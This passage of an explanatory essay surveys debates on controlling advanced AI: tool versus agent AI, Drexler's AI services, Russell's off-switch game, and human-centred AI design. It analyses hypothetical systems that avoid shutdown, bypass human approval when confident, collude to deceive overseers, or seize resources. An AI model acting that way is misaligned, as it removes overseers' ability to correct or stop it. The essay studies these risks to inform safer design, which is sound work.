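These types overlap. An oracle can be a tool, or it can be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. A genie with a very broad command is hard to tell from a sovereign. Bostrom also thought each type could more or less imitate the others, since someone could ask an oracle how to build a genie. He therefore regarded them as different approaches to control, with much the same ultimate capability.

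Bostrom wrote that a genie seems more dangerous than an oracle because it needs access to the world. Anyone who planned to confine a genie tightly might as well ask it for blueprints instead of having it act. But both oracles and genies leave great power with whoever gives the orders, and that person may be foolish or wicked. A sovereign with good aims would not depend on one person in this way, so it is not obviously the most dangerous of the three.

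Grace pointed out that a genie giving a preview has to summarise a large and complicated future in a short conversation. If it misunderstands what people value, it will not know which details to mention. A preview is therefore useful mainly when the genie suspects that something might bother the user but is not sure.

Bostrom doubted the safety of tools that receive only a definition of success and have to find their own solution. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes his argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). To search well, such software may have to plan its own search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how much computing power to use. A sufficiently powerful search might produce a plan that starts by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. If the software carried out that plan, it could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concluded that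 the safety of tools "may be illusory", and that it could be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see which criteria determine what it does.

This argument applies only if the search covers actions in the real world and the software can take them. A route planner will find only roads, however thoroughly it searches. A planner with a fixed amount of computing power and no network connection could propose getting more computers but could not get them. Grace also noted that Bostrom assumed a powerful tool would be a search process. She imagined a program that is told what someone plans to do and describes the main consequences, choosing its words for accuracy and not for their effect on the world. Bostrom's warning applies best when a tool is versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent, the case he had in mind, and its developer assumes it is safe because nobody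 gave it a goal.

### Whether agents win commercially

Branwen accepted for the sake of argument that tools might be safer and asked whether anyone would keep using them. He gave a two-part answer, and either part could be true without the other.

The commercial half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole process when one part of it gets faster. If a person's approval takes a share h of the total time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s). When approval takes half the time, a machine ten times faster makes the process only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast machine only doubles its speed. So the faster the machine gets, the more a company gains by removing the person, and a firm that trades in microseconds cannot have a person approve its trades at all.

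People who work with a machine may also stop improving its results. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer proposed moves and the person picked among them. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, teams increasingly lost through human errors, including slips of the mouse, and the person's main remaining job was to prepare openings. Like Bainbridge, he expected supervisors to lose their skill, until they introduced more errors than they corrected.

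People also rarely want just a recommendation. They use Google Maps to get somewhere, and would prefer not to have to drive. Maes had made much the same point about repairing her car.

Branwen granted that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow agents down or stop them. The pressure to use agents also depends on the work. Grace observed that checking in with an AI once a day might be a very small burden, while approving every internal decision would make it extremely slow. Horvitz's rule adds another limit, since the more harm a wrong action would do, the more certain a buyer should want to be before letting a machine act.

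The commercial half of Branwen's argument would be false if, given equally capable systems at similar prices and no legal constraints, buyers for years preferred the ones that wait for approval. It would also be false if teams of people and machines kept beating machines alone. Trading and chess support his argument, but both have clear rules and quick results, which much other work lacks. Consumers can now buy agents that act on their behalf, as he would have predicted. Eric Drexler, an engineer, later argued that narrow services would win economically instead.

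Even if Branwen is right about what sells, people may not benefit from it. He cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". That is an improvement by the company's measure, which may not reflect whether viewers benefited.

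Branwen suspected that Google Maps had become a "secret agent". Google presumably tests variations on users to increase usage, and the program's directions change the traffic that it then measures. Drivers can still refuse any route, so the program is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. But Google is maximising something that drivers have no say in.

### Whether agents become more intelligent

Branwen also claimed that a system that can take actions will be better even at answering questions, because learning and thinking involve choices. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, a system can choose which examples to study and how much to adjust after each. It can also help design its own successor, or run experiments in the world.

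A program that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a chemical changes colour at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a program has to find that temperature to within about a degree. If it tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 results. If it can choose, it tests 500 first, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten tests are enough, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, if ε is the acceptable error, the number of tests grows with 1/ε when the temperatures are random, but only with the logarithm of 1/ε when the program chooses them.

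AlphaGo is his best example from practice. It first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it reached positions that had not occurred in human games and learned from their outcomes.

Branwen also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. He noted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and plans far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof is valid for the best possible agent, but doesn't tell us how good the agent a developer ends up with will be. It also doesn't establish whether agents are strictly better at answering questions. A company might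 reasonably prefer a tool that is slightly worse at its best and much less harmful when it goes wrong.

The larger difficulty is that Branwen and Karnofsky meant different things by "tool". Branwen's tool learns passively from whatever data it receives, while Karnofsky's only has to leave its recommendations for someone else to carry out. A route planner that decides which roads to examine first makes one of the choices Branwen attributes to agents, but it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition because it only displays a route. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself in a simulated game, but the finished program can suggest moves for a person to make. In the temperature example, the program could display "test 500 degrees next" and leave the test to a chemist.

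Most of Branwen's examples therefore show that active learning makes better systems, which people could still use as tools. The exception is learning that requires more real-world experiments than people can approve or perform in time. In that case, agents would be more intelligent than tools as well as faster, though again because people are slow.

Branwen's claim about learning would be wrong if passive systems matched active ones on hard, unfamiliar problems, given equal data and computing power. Language models provide some evidence on each side. They gained remarkably general abilities by predicting text that people had written, which is passive learning on a huge scale. But developers now usually add reinforcement learning, the kind of training Branwen favoured. He later said that GPT-3, an early language model, had changed his view of a different danger, that a tool might start to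 behave like an agent. He had thought this danger mostly theoretical until he saw how well a program trained only to predict text could imitate an agent.

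## Separate services, and machines unsure of their goal, 2016 to 2019

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Branwen mostly compared one very capable tool with one very capable agent. In the following years, Eric Drexler and Stuart Russell each rejected that choice. Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, wanted to spread the capability over many limited systems, so that none had to be a superintelligent agent. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was willing to let machines act as agents, but wanted them to be unsure what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction.

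### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a model he calls comprehensive AI services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and computing power. The services are comprehensive if together they can do everything an AGI could do, at a superintelligent level. No fixed list of services could cover every task, so the model relies on services that develop other services.

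Drexler thought AI progress could accelerate without any machine changing itself. Earlier writers had imagined that acceleration coming from a machine that improves itself until it leaves humanity behind. In Drexler's account, people use AI to automate more and more of the tasks that make up AI research, such as finding better training methods or designing chips, so each advance speeds up the next. The result is a stream of separate products that developers can test before release.

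Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then it would stop. He argued that stronger optimisation makes such a system more focused, because any computation spent on something else is wasted, so its components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument is good when developers penalise waste and the task has a clear end. It is weaker when computing is cheap and developers reward only the final result, since a system could then do a lot of unrelated computation with little penalty.

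### Developing a cancer drug

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had asked what a superintelligent system might do if people told it to cure cancer. It might steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the living world, or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answered that nobody would sensibly treat cancer research as a single job, because it already consists of many different ones. He described the division of work in general terms. For a new drug, it might go like this:

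1. One service asks the researchers what they want, perhaps a molecule that blocks a protein tumours need and spares the liver. Another turns their answer into a technical specification.
2. A design service generates candidate molecules, simulates each one and scores it against the specification. The score includes constraints that nobody thought to mention, such as not poisoning the patient.
3. Rival services look for faults in the best candidates, and others describe what a trial would mean for the people taking part.
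4. Researchers and regulators decide what to fund and whether to allow tests on animals and patients.
5. Laboratory services run the approved experiments, and developers use the results to improve the design service.

None of these services has the task of curing cancer, so a kidnapping would not help any of them do its task. Drexler also thought oversight would add little burden here, because laws and ethical rules already require it. A model trained to predict what people would object to could flag the most troubling proposals for the overseers.

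The scheme deals well with Soares's story. But the people in step 4 must still approve molecules they could not have designed, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised with his DNA sequence. They depend on the rival services in step 3 to find what they would miss, and those services must not collude to deceive them. Drexler thought such collusion would be fragile. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he recommends giving competitors, critics and monitors different training and limited ways to communicate. Developers would have to maintain that separation deliberately, since it is often cheaper to use one model for everything.

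### Whether separate services can compete

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, set out his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that powerful services would each be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that complex tasks divide neatly, and gave his own essay as an example. To write it, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on conversations, reading and much background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold it while another wrote the essay. He thought an AGI might well have parts, but the best parts might be ones that no human would choose or understand. Systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming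 systems whose structure people had designed.

He also pointed out that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need those abilities, it is probably cheaper to build them once, in a system that can pick up new tasks quickly. That system would be the kind of AGI Drexler wanted to avoid.

Drexler disputed the general claim that a unified agent would be more efficient. He argued that putting work inside one agent doesn't remove any of it, since an agent that designs spacecraft still has to generate, simulate and score designs. A set of services can also include one that coordinates the rest and gives the user a single point of contact, so in his view an agent would offer buyers nothing extra. He has a fair point about what services could do, but it doesn't establish how much they would cost.

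*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, argues that Drexler missed the importance of foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. It compares the cost of automation in two imaginary economies. In one, automating each task costs $1 trillion, so 100 tasks cost $100 trillion. In the other, a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, so 100 tasks cost about $1.1 trillion. The essay still expects specialised versions, because small models are cheaper to run and a translator does not need the abilities of a chief executive. But only a few firms could afford to make the general models, and a fault in one could spread to every service built on it. That would also weaken Drexler's competing AI critics, which might all have the same blind spot.

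### Whether the services add up to an agent

Even if every service is safe by itself, something has to choose and combine services for each new task. Ngo argued that this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out plans over long periods. If the overseer came to pursue its own goal, it could use all the other services to achieve it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version can compete.

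Ngo also expected companies to remove people from decisions that AI made better than they did, a pressure Branwen had described. Eventually a firm's linked systems might amount to one agent instructed to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler's reply about human decision-makers depends on distinguishing tactics from strategy. People will hand missile defence and high-speed trading to machines because these tasks require fast reactions. Quality matters more than speed in long-term planning, and a system that can make excellent decisions can offer a person excellent options instead. He noted that the United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy provides for a very fast response. He therefore expected senior people to keep their authority. That seems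 plausible for a head of government, who has reasons to want that authority. It is less plausible for an investor who wants money and does not care how a machine earns it, and Drexler wrote that agents built to maximise money pose "particularly difficult problems".

He had no complete answer to the wider danger. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour need further study. Good services would also make it easier to build a dangerous agent, but he hoped the services would arrive first and help people defend themselves.

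Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would come first, and thought a superintelligence made of them much less likely to cause a catastrophe. He still wanted most safety research to focus on unified agents, because he expected them to overtake services eventually. He reasoned, with illustrative figures, that cutting a 50 per cent risk from agents by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk from services by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. The argument fails if work on services is much easier than work on agents.

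### How far today's systems match

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler saw the kind of AI he had described emerging in systems where one model directs many specialised components. Biomni, from a group at Stanford, uses a language model to direct 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. NovelSeek, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses several agents to develop training methods and architectures for particular scientific tasks, which comes close to a service that develops services.

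Drexler expects economics to favour this arrangement. The cost of training a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more data. The same computing budget could therefore train one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) or 100 models with 50 billion each. This comparison leaves out the cost of finding experts, preparing data and coordinating the models, which he acknowledges has limited the results so far.

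He also admits that he had "no idea" how strong and general language models would become. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thinks this undermines his forecast, because AI has been moving towards one large system that acts as a unified whole. Both views are partly right. Today's scaffolded systems resemble Drexler's picture in how people use them, since a scaffold can give a model one bounded task at a time, but a single general model often fills many of the roles. Instructions and permissions then set the boundaries of each service, and whoever runs the scaffold can change them in minutes.

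The model that directs the others also closely resembles Ngo's overseer. Drexler grants that it could command enormous resources even if it had few abilities of its own. To address this, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* recommends organising the work as a careful institution would. Several systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from AI, specialised systems carry out bounded parts, and others review the results. An organisation could use general models in every role if it kept the roles separate. A coding agent that plans, acts and checks its own work for hours does not fit this description, even if it consists of many components.

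### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's proposal applies when people do want an agent. The usual approach is to give a machine a fixed goal, but the machine then has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines that try to achieve what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of several approaches to alignment, describes the result as systems that defer to human correction instead of pursuing a fixed target.

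The mathematical form of the idea is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines the game by these elements:

- the possible situations, and the actions open to the person and to the machine
- a rule for how actions change the situation
- a set Θ of possible objectives, and a function R that gives the reward under each
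- the starting probabilities P₀, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less

The person knows which objective in Θ is the real one, but the machine has only a probability for each, so it has to learn from what the person does. If someone booking a trip rejects the cheapest hotel, the machine should raise its estimate of how much they care about comfort. How far to raise it depends on how the person generally chooses, because a rejection is stronger evidence from someone who reads every listing than from someone who clicks at random.

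### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues worked out what a machine unsure of its goal would do about its off switch. The machine is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. A flawless human allows the action when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad.

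| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a flawless human | +10 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best choice because the human's decision gives the machine information it lacked, which lets it keep the good outcome and avoid the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the machine believes. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

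Real people make mistakes, so let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) = 6 − 6e. A bad action goes ahead with probability e, which contributes 0.4 × (−10) × e = −4e. Waiting is therefore worth 6 − 10e, which exceeds the 2 from acting at once only when e is below 0.4. For example, waiting is worth 3.5 if the human is wrong a quarter of the time, and 1 if the human decides by flipping a coin.

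The limit on human error depends on how sure the machine is. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is therefore worth 10(1 − p − e) more than acting, so the machine should wait only if e, the human's chance of error, is less than 1 − p, the chance that the action is bad. At p = 0.6 the human must err less than 40 per cent of the time, and at p = 0.99 less than 1 per cent. When the machine is certain that the action is good, p = 1, so waiting is worth 10 − 10e and acting is worth 10. The machine then has no incentive to wait, and any chance of human error makes it prefer to bypass the switch.

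Higher stakes give the machine more reason to defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, a machine that was 99 per cent sure its action was good would still defer to a person with an error rate of up to about 9 per cent. Horvitz's rule for office software has the same property.

Sometimes the machine ought to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the car has a clear task and the toddler has poor judgement, it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality, and finds that the decision still depends on the machine's confidence in itself compared with its confidence in the human.

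A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the original paper, people err more often when little is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time, but an action worth 10 only about 12 per cent of the time. If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

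Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to the real value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's judgement, which falls to zero as the machine's uncertainty does. The second term is the machine's expected loss if the switch went off at random.

A machine that is very unsure of its goal cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. Making a machine safer by adding uncertainty therefore makes it less useful, especially for complex work.

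### When the incentive fails

In the game, the machine can learn about the human's wishes only by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example above, a machine that could find out whether the action was good without the human would expect 6, which is more than the 6 − 10e it would expect with a human who sometimes errs. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why AI might come to treat human control as a drawback, stresses the condition that the machine has no other way to learn. A very capable machine would presumably have many other ways, so it may have the least incentive to leave the switch working, even though people would most need it to.

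The machine may also know things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that such a machine will sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. An invented medical case shows why. A machine has seen a patient's test result, a doctor knows the patient's history, and neither can tell the other. The four combinations are equally likely, and the treatment has these values:

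| | Favourable history | Unfavourable history |
|---|---|---|
| Strong test result | 10 | 2 |
| Weak test result | 4 | −10 |

If the machine always waits, a doctor who sees an unfavourable history averages 2 and −10 and stops the treatment. The average value is then (10 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.5. If the machine treats at once after a strong result and waits only after a weak one, the average is (10 + 2 + 4 + 0)/4 = 4. Under the best joint plan, the machine therefore bypasses the doctor half the time. Complete communication would solve the problem in this case, but Garber and colleagues found that adding a limited communication channel can make the machine defer less, even though it reduces the gap in knowledge.

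Some researchers have responded by seeking deference that does not depend on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Nayebi, gives the machine several utilities. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), which reviews this work, these utilities are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and argues for combining uncertainty with incomplete preferences, meaning that the machine does not rank every pair of outcomes. The aim is a machine that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and otherwise does its job well.

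All of these results assume that the machine already has the right kind of objective. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat a request to shut down as a credible signal of them, and that sceptics have to assume the agent is badly confused about those preferences or largely indifferent to them. That assumption is plausible, because developers shape a neural network's goals only indirectly, through training, and the off-switch theorem cannot show whether training will produce the right ones.

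Researchers have made progress on building such systems at a small scale. *The Oversight Game* credits AssistanceZero, a program that helps players in the building game Minecraft, with the first scalable method for solving assistance games. AssistanceZero worked with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, a Minecraft player has a definite goal that the machine can discover, while people's wider aims may not be definite enough to discover in this way.

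*The Specification Trap* makes this objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If some human values cannot be measured on a common scale, then nobody has a single utility function for the machine to learn. A machine designed to be unsure which function is correct would still assume that one exists. The objection matters less for the off switch itself, since a person can sensibly stop a machine without a complete ranking of outcomes. It matters more when the machine acts on its estimate of what someone wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that inferring a preference does not give a machine a mandate to act on it. A machine could correctly infer that its owner would be happier in a smaller house and still have no authority to sell her current one.

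## Defining human-centred AI, 2019 to 2026

Russell's machines would have to work out what people want. Specialists in human-computer interaction, who study how people use software, gave that task to designers, and from about 2019 many of them called the result human-centred AI. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, trace the phrase to a 1999 paper, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) dates the first research institute of that name, at Stanford University, to 2018.

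About two in three of the 109 papers on human-centred AI that Schmager and colleagues reviewed did not define the term. The rest most often relied on Ben Shneiderman's definition, which describes AI that amplifies and enhances what people can do and is reliable, safe and trustworthy.

### Control and automation on separate axes

In 1997 Shneiderman argued that users should control their software directly instead of delegating to agents. By 2020 he thought a good design could let them keep control while the computer did most of the work. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objected to scales like Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, on which every step towards automation reduces the operator's control. He proposed rating a system's automation and its user's control separately. The two ratings produce four regions, shown here with his examples.

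| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycles, pianos, baking | Lifts, phone cameras |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

Shneiderman usually aimed for both high human control and high automation, but he made exceptions. People play the piano partly for the pleasure of getting better at it, so a machine that played for them would defeat the purpose. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide anything, and he accepted such devices if their designers tested them extensively and kept monitoring them in use. Complex and poorly understood tasks, where circumstances vary, need a person in control. The computer can take over more once circumstances become standard, as they did in lift shafts.

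He also warned against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which some designs prevent. An ignition lock that tests a driver's breath for alcohol stops a drunk driver from starting the car, and a jet's reverse thrusters engage only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

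His most convincing case is the phone camera, which gives users far more automation, and also more control, than the autofocus camera that blurred his colleague's pictures in 1997. It adjusts the aperture and corrects for shaking hands. It also shows the picture before the user takes it, so someone who sees that it has focused on a bush can tap the person standing behind the bush to refocus.

### A pain pump in four versions

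Shneiderman worked one medical device through all four regions. Patients recovering from surgery often need morphine, and too much of it can kill them. A designer could build the pump in these ways:

1. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times (low automation, low control).
2. A machine sets each dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, which cannot tell how much pain the patient feels (high automation, low control).
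3. The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. A lock blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over one to four hours (low automation, high control).
4. The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose from the sensors and the patient's medical details. The pump explains its limits, and staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps at once (high automation, high control).

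Suppose that in the third version each squeeze delivers 1 milligram and the lock lasts 6 minutes. The patient can then take at most 10 milligrams an hour. If the cap is 30 milligrams in four hours, someone who squeezes at every opportunity reaches it after about three hours and must wait.

The fourth pump may well be the best, but its patient probably has less control than the patient with the third. Squeezing the third pump's trigger delivers a dose the patient can predict, whereas the fourth pump's patient can only request a dose, and the software decides how much to give. The patient gains an explanation and probably a better dose. The extra control belongs to the staff, who can review records and deal with failures. Shneiderman counts all of this as human control, which makes it easier for a highly automated system to score well.

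### How far the claim holds

Neither axis has agreed units, and Shneiderman himself called for objective measures of both. Without them, careful readers can place the same product in different regions. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* gives spell checking as an example of automation that preserves the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that calls the framework revolutionary, puts a word processor with a spell-checker under low control. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023) adds that one system can have features in several regions. For example, a teaching program might let pupils choose their own exercises but grade their work with no way to appeal.

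A modest version of Shneiderman's claim is nevertheless clearly true. Many products are badly designed, and a better design can give people more control without removing any automation. Sheridan and Verplank's single scale therefore leaves something out. But the trade-off between control and automation may remain once a design is good. Tapping to refocus a camera takes a second, and a bad photograph does little harm. In a driverless taxi, though, more control for the passenger would probably mean more crashes.

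Shneiderman approaches control in cars much as he does in his fourth pump. He judged that the self-driving cars of 2020 had high automation but inadequate human control, and he hoped for cars with high levels of both by 2040. Drivers would have less to do, and staff in regional centres, like air-traffic controllers, would supervise thousands of cars and adjust their speeds to suit the weather. He also suspected that passengers would not be able to read or sleep safely in a car within the next decade. Waymo's passengers can already do that, while remote staff watch the fleet. He forecast the supervision well, but his plan gives passengers no more control than they have now.

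### Agents that outpace their users

The framework is harder to apply to an AI agent that works faster than anyone can follow. Suppose an agent takes 600 steps in an hour, opening files, running programs and sending messages, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each step. Checking one hour of the agent's work would take five hours. A user who approves everything without looking has only nominal control.

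Shneiderman reserved the airbag's region for predictable tasks that designers can test thoroughly in advance. Such an agent is fast enough to belong there, but people buy agents for varied work that nobody has fully specified, and he thought human control was essential for work like that. The agent therefore needs human supervision, but it acts too fast for a person to check every step.

His design principles, which resemble those of direct manipulation, suggest a way round this. Actions should be visible and reversible, and the system should report what it has done. A lift passenger chooses a floor, watches the display and can tell on arrival whether the lift has stopped at the right one, without reviewing the motor's movements. Similarly, a programmer could have an agent work on a copy of the code, test the result and discard it if it is bad, and so control the outcome without reading every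 step.

This works when a result is easier to check than to produce, and when a mistake can safely go uncorrected until somebody finds it. It fails for an agent that can make payments or publish private documents. Shneiderman discussed trading algorithms that lost billions of dollars in a few minutes, and noted that market managers with good logs can often repair the damage. But cancelling a trade afterwards gives less control than stopping it beforehand, and even good logs can't make a published document secret again.

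High automation and high control are compatible for some fast agents, depending on what the developer lets them access. A developer could let an agent run freely on reversible steps and make it stop before irreversible ones. This restores control but gives up some automation, the trade-off Shneiderman hoped to avoid. By his standards, an agent that does unfamiliar, irreversible work too fast for anyone to intervene is excessively automated.

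### Xu's framework

Wei Xu, a specialist in human factors, proposed a broader framework in 2019. As Schmager and colleagues report it, the framework covers ethics, technology and usability. Under it, designers should avoid discriminating against people or replacing them, make the technology more like human intelligence, and produce something that people can understand and find useful.

A program that draws up nurses' shifts illustrates the difference. A designer following Shneiderman would let the head nurse see a draft, change it, undo the change and look up why the program had moved somebody. A designer following Xu would do most of this, but would also have to check whether the program kept giving the worst shifts to the same people and whether the hospital planned to dismiss its schedulers. Shneiderman mentions fairness and hopes his framework will support it, but says working out usable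 rules for it is beyond his paper.

Shneiderman and Xu disagree more sharply about imitating people. Shneiderman based his framework on the belief that people and computers are different, and he rejected the idea of computers as teammates. The technical part of Xu's original framework favoured imitating people. A revised version from 2022 moved closer to Shneiderman's position and gave designers a rough procedure in which they find out what people need, build prototypes, test them with users, and aim for AI that people control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents Shneiderman and Xu as founders of one approach, in which AI augments people and they oversee it from design to everyday use.

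### Official wording

In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines saying that AI should be human-centric and rest on a commitment to use it "in the service of humanity and the common good" (quoted in Schmager et al.). That commitment alone gives designers little guidance, but the group also listed seven voluntary requirements, including human oversight, transparency, accountability, and social and environmental well-being. A developer who follows them must be able to explain how people will supervise the system and who will be responsible for its mistakes.

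The EU's AI Act, which became binding law in 2024, also names human-centric AI among its aims. Most of its design rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The Act also bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated matters.

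The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. Under these principles, everyone involved in an AI system should respect human rights and democratic values throughout the system's life, and include safeguards such as human oversight. The only condition on the safeguards is that they suit the context, so designers have to choose which ones to use.

Official texts therefore put more weight on rights, while Shneiderman puts more on helping people perform well. A shift-planning program could satisfy the EU's expert group and still be so clumsy that nurses hated it. Another could give a manager very good control over a rota that treated the nurses unfairly.

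### What the reviews found

Several teams have tried to establish what researchers mean by human-centred AI. Wilkens, Cost Reyes and colleagues (2021), in *Understandings and perspectives of human-centered AI*, analysed 85 publications related to work and found five meanings:

- AI makes up for human weaknesses, for instance by watching for fatigue in truck drivers.
- The AI itself becomes more reliable and easier to explain, for instance when doctors help to classify the data behind a diagnostic program.
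- AI protects people's health, as when a factory robot takes over physically punishing work.
- AI develops people's abilities, so that a doctor working with it makes better decisions and also becomes a better doctor.
- People keep power over AI, for instance through agreements between employers and works councils about what the technology may do.

Wilkens and colleagues suspect that three of these (compensating for weakness, protecting health and developing ability) cannot be fully reconciled, because they rest on contradictory ideas of human nature. They call the focus on weakness a modern form of Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of engineering a worker's every movement. "Contradictory" may be too strong, since the same driver can be tired one day and capable of learning the next. But whether designers see the driver mainly as a source of error or as a skilled worker does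 affect whether they build a system that overrides him or one that informs him.

A follow-up, *Configurations of human-centered AI at work* (2023), covered 101 articles and divided human-centred AI into eight criteria. Two of them, trustworthiness and explainability, concern the technology. Three concern employees: preventing job loss, protecting health, and giving people control and room to grow. Three concern the organisation: compensating for human weaknesses, using the knowledge of the people who do the work, and building a culture of safety and accountability. The review found that people tend to stress the criterion closest to their own job, and that no single group looked after all eight. Computer scientists write about explainability and engineers about efficiency, while works councils and unions are the natural defenders of employment.

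The same review judged that the AI Act, then still a draft, mainly addressed the two criteria about technology. That seems a little harsh, given the Act's rules on human oversight, but it is fair about employment, because a company can comply with the Act's design rules and still use the resulting system to dismiss half its staff.

Research at the main conferences is just as selective. Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 papers from four of them in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*. The papers focused mainly on governance, fairness and explainability, with less attention to privacy, security and human flourishing. The reviewers cite earlier evidence that ordinary users may care more about their own safety and privacy than about fairness. Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped the literature on human-centred AI alone and complained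 of considerable ambiguity about what the term means. They found work on explainable AI, design and evaluation methods, teams of people and AI, and ethics. Such teams are therefore an established topic, although the field's most cited author thinks computers should not be teammates.

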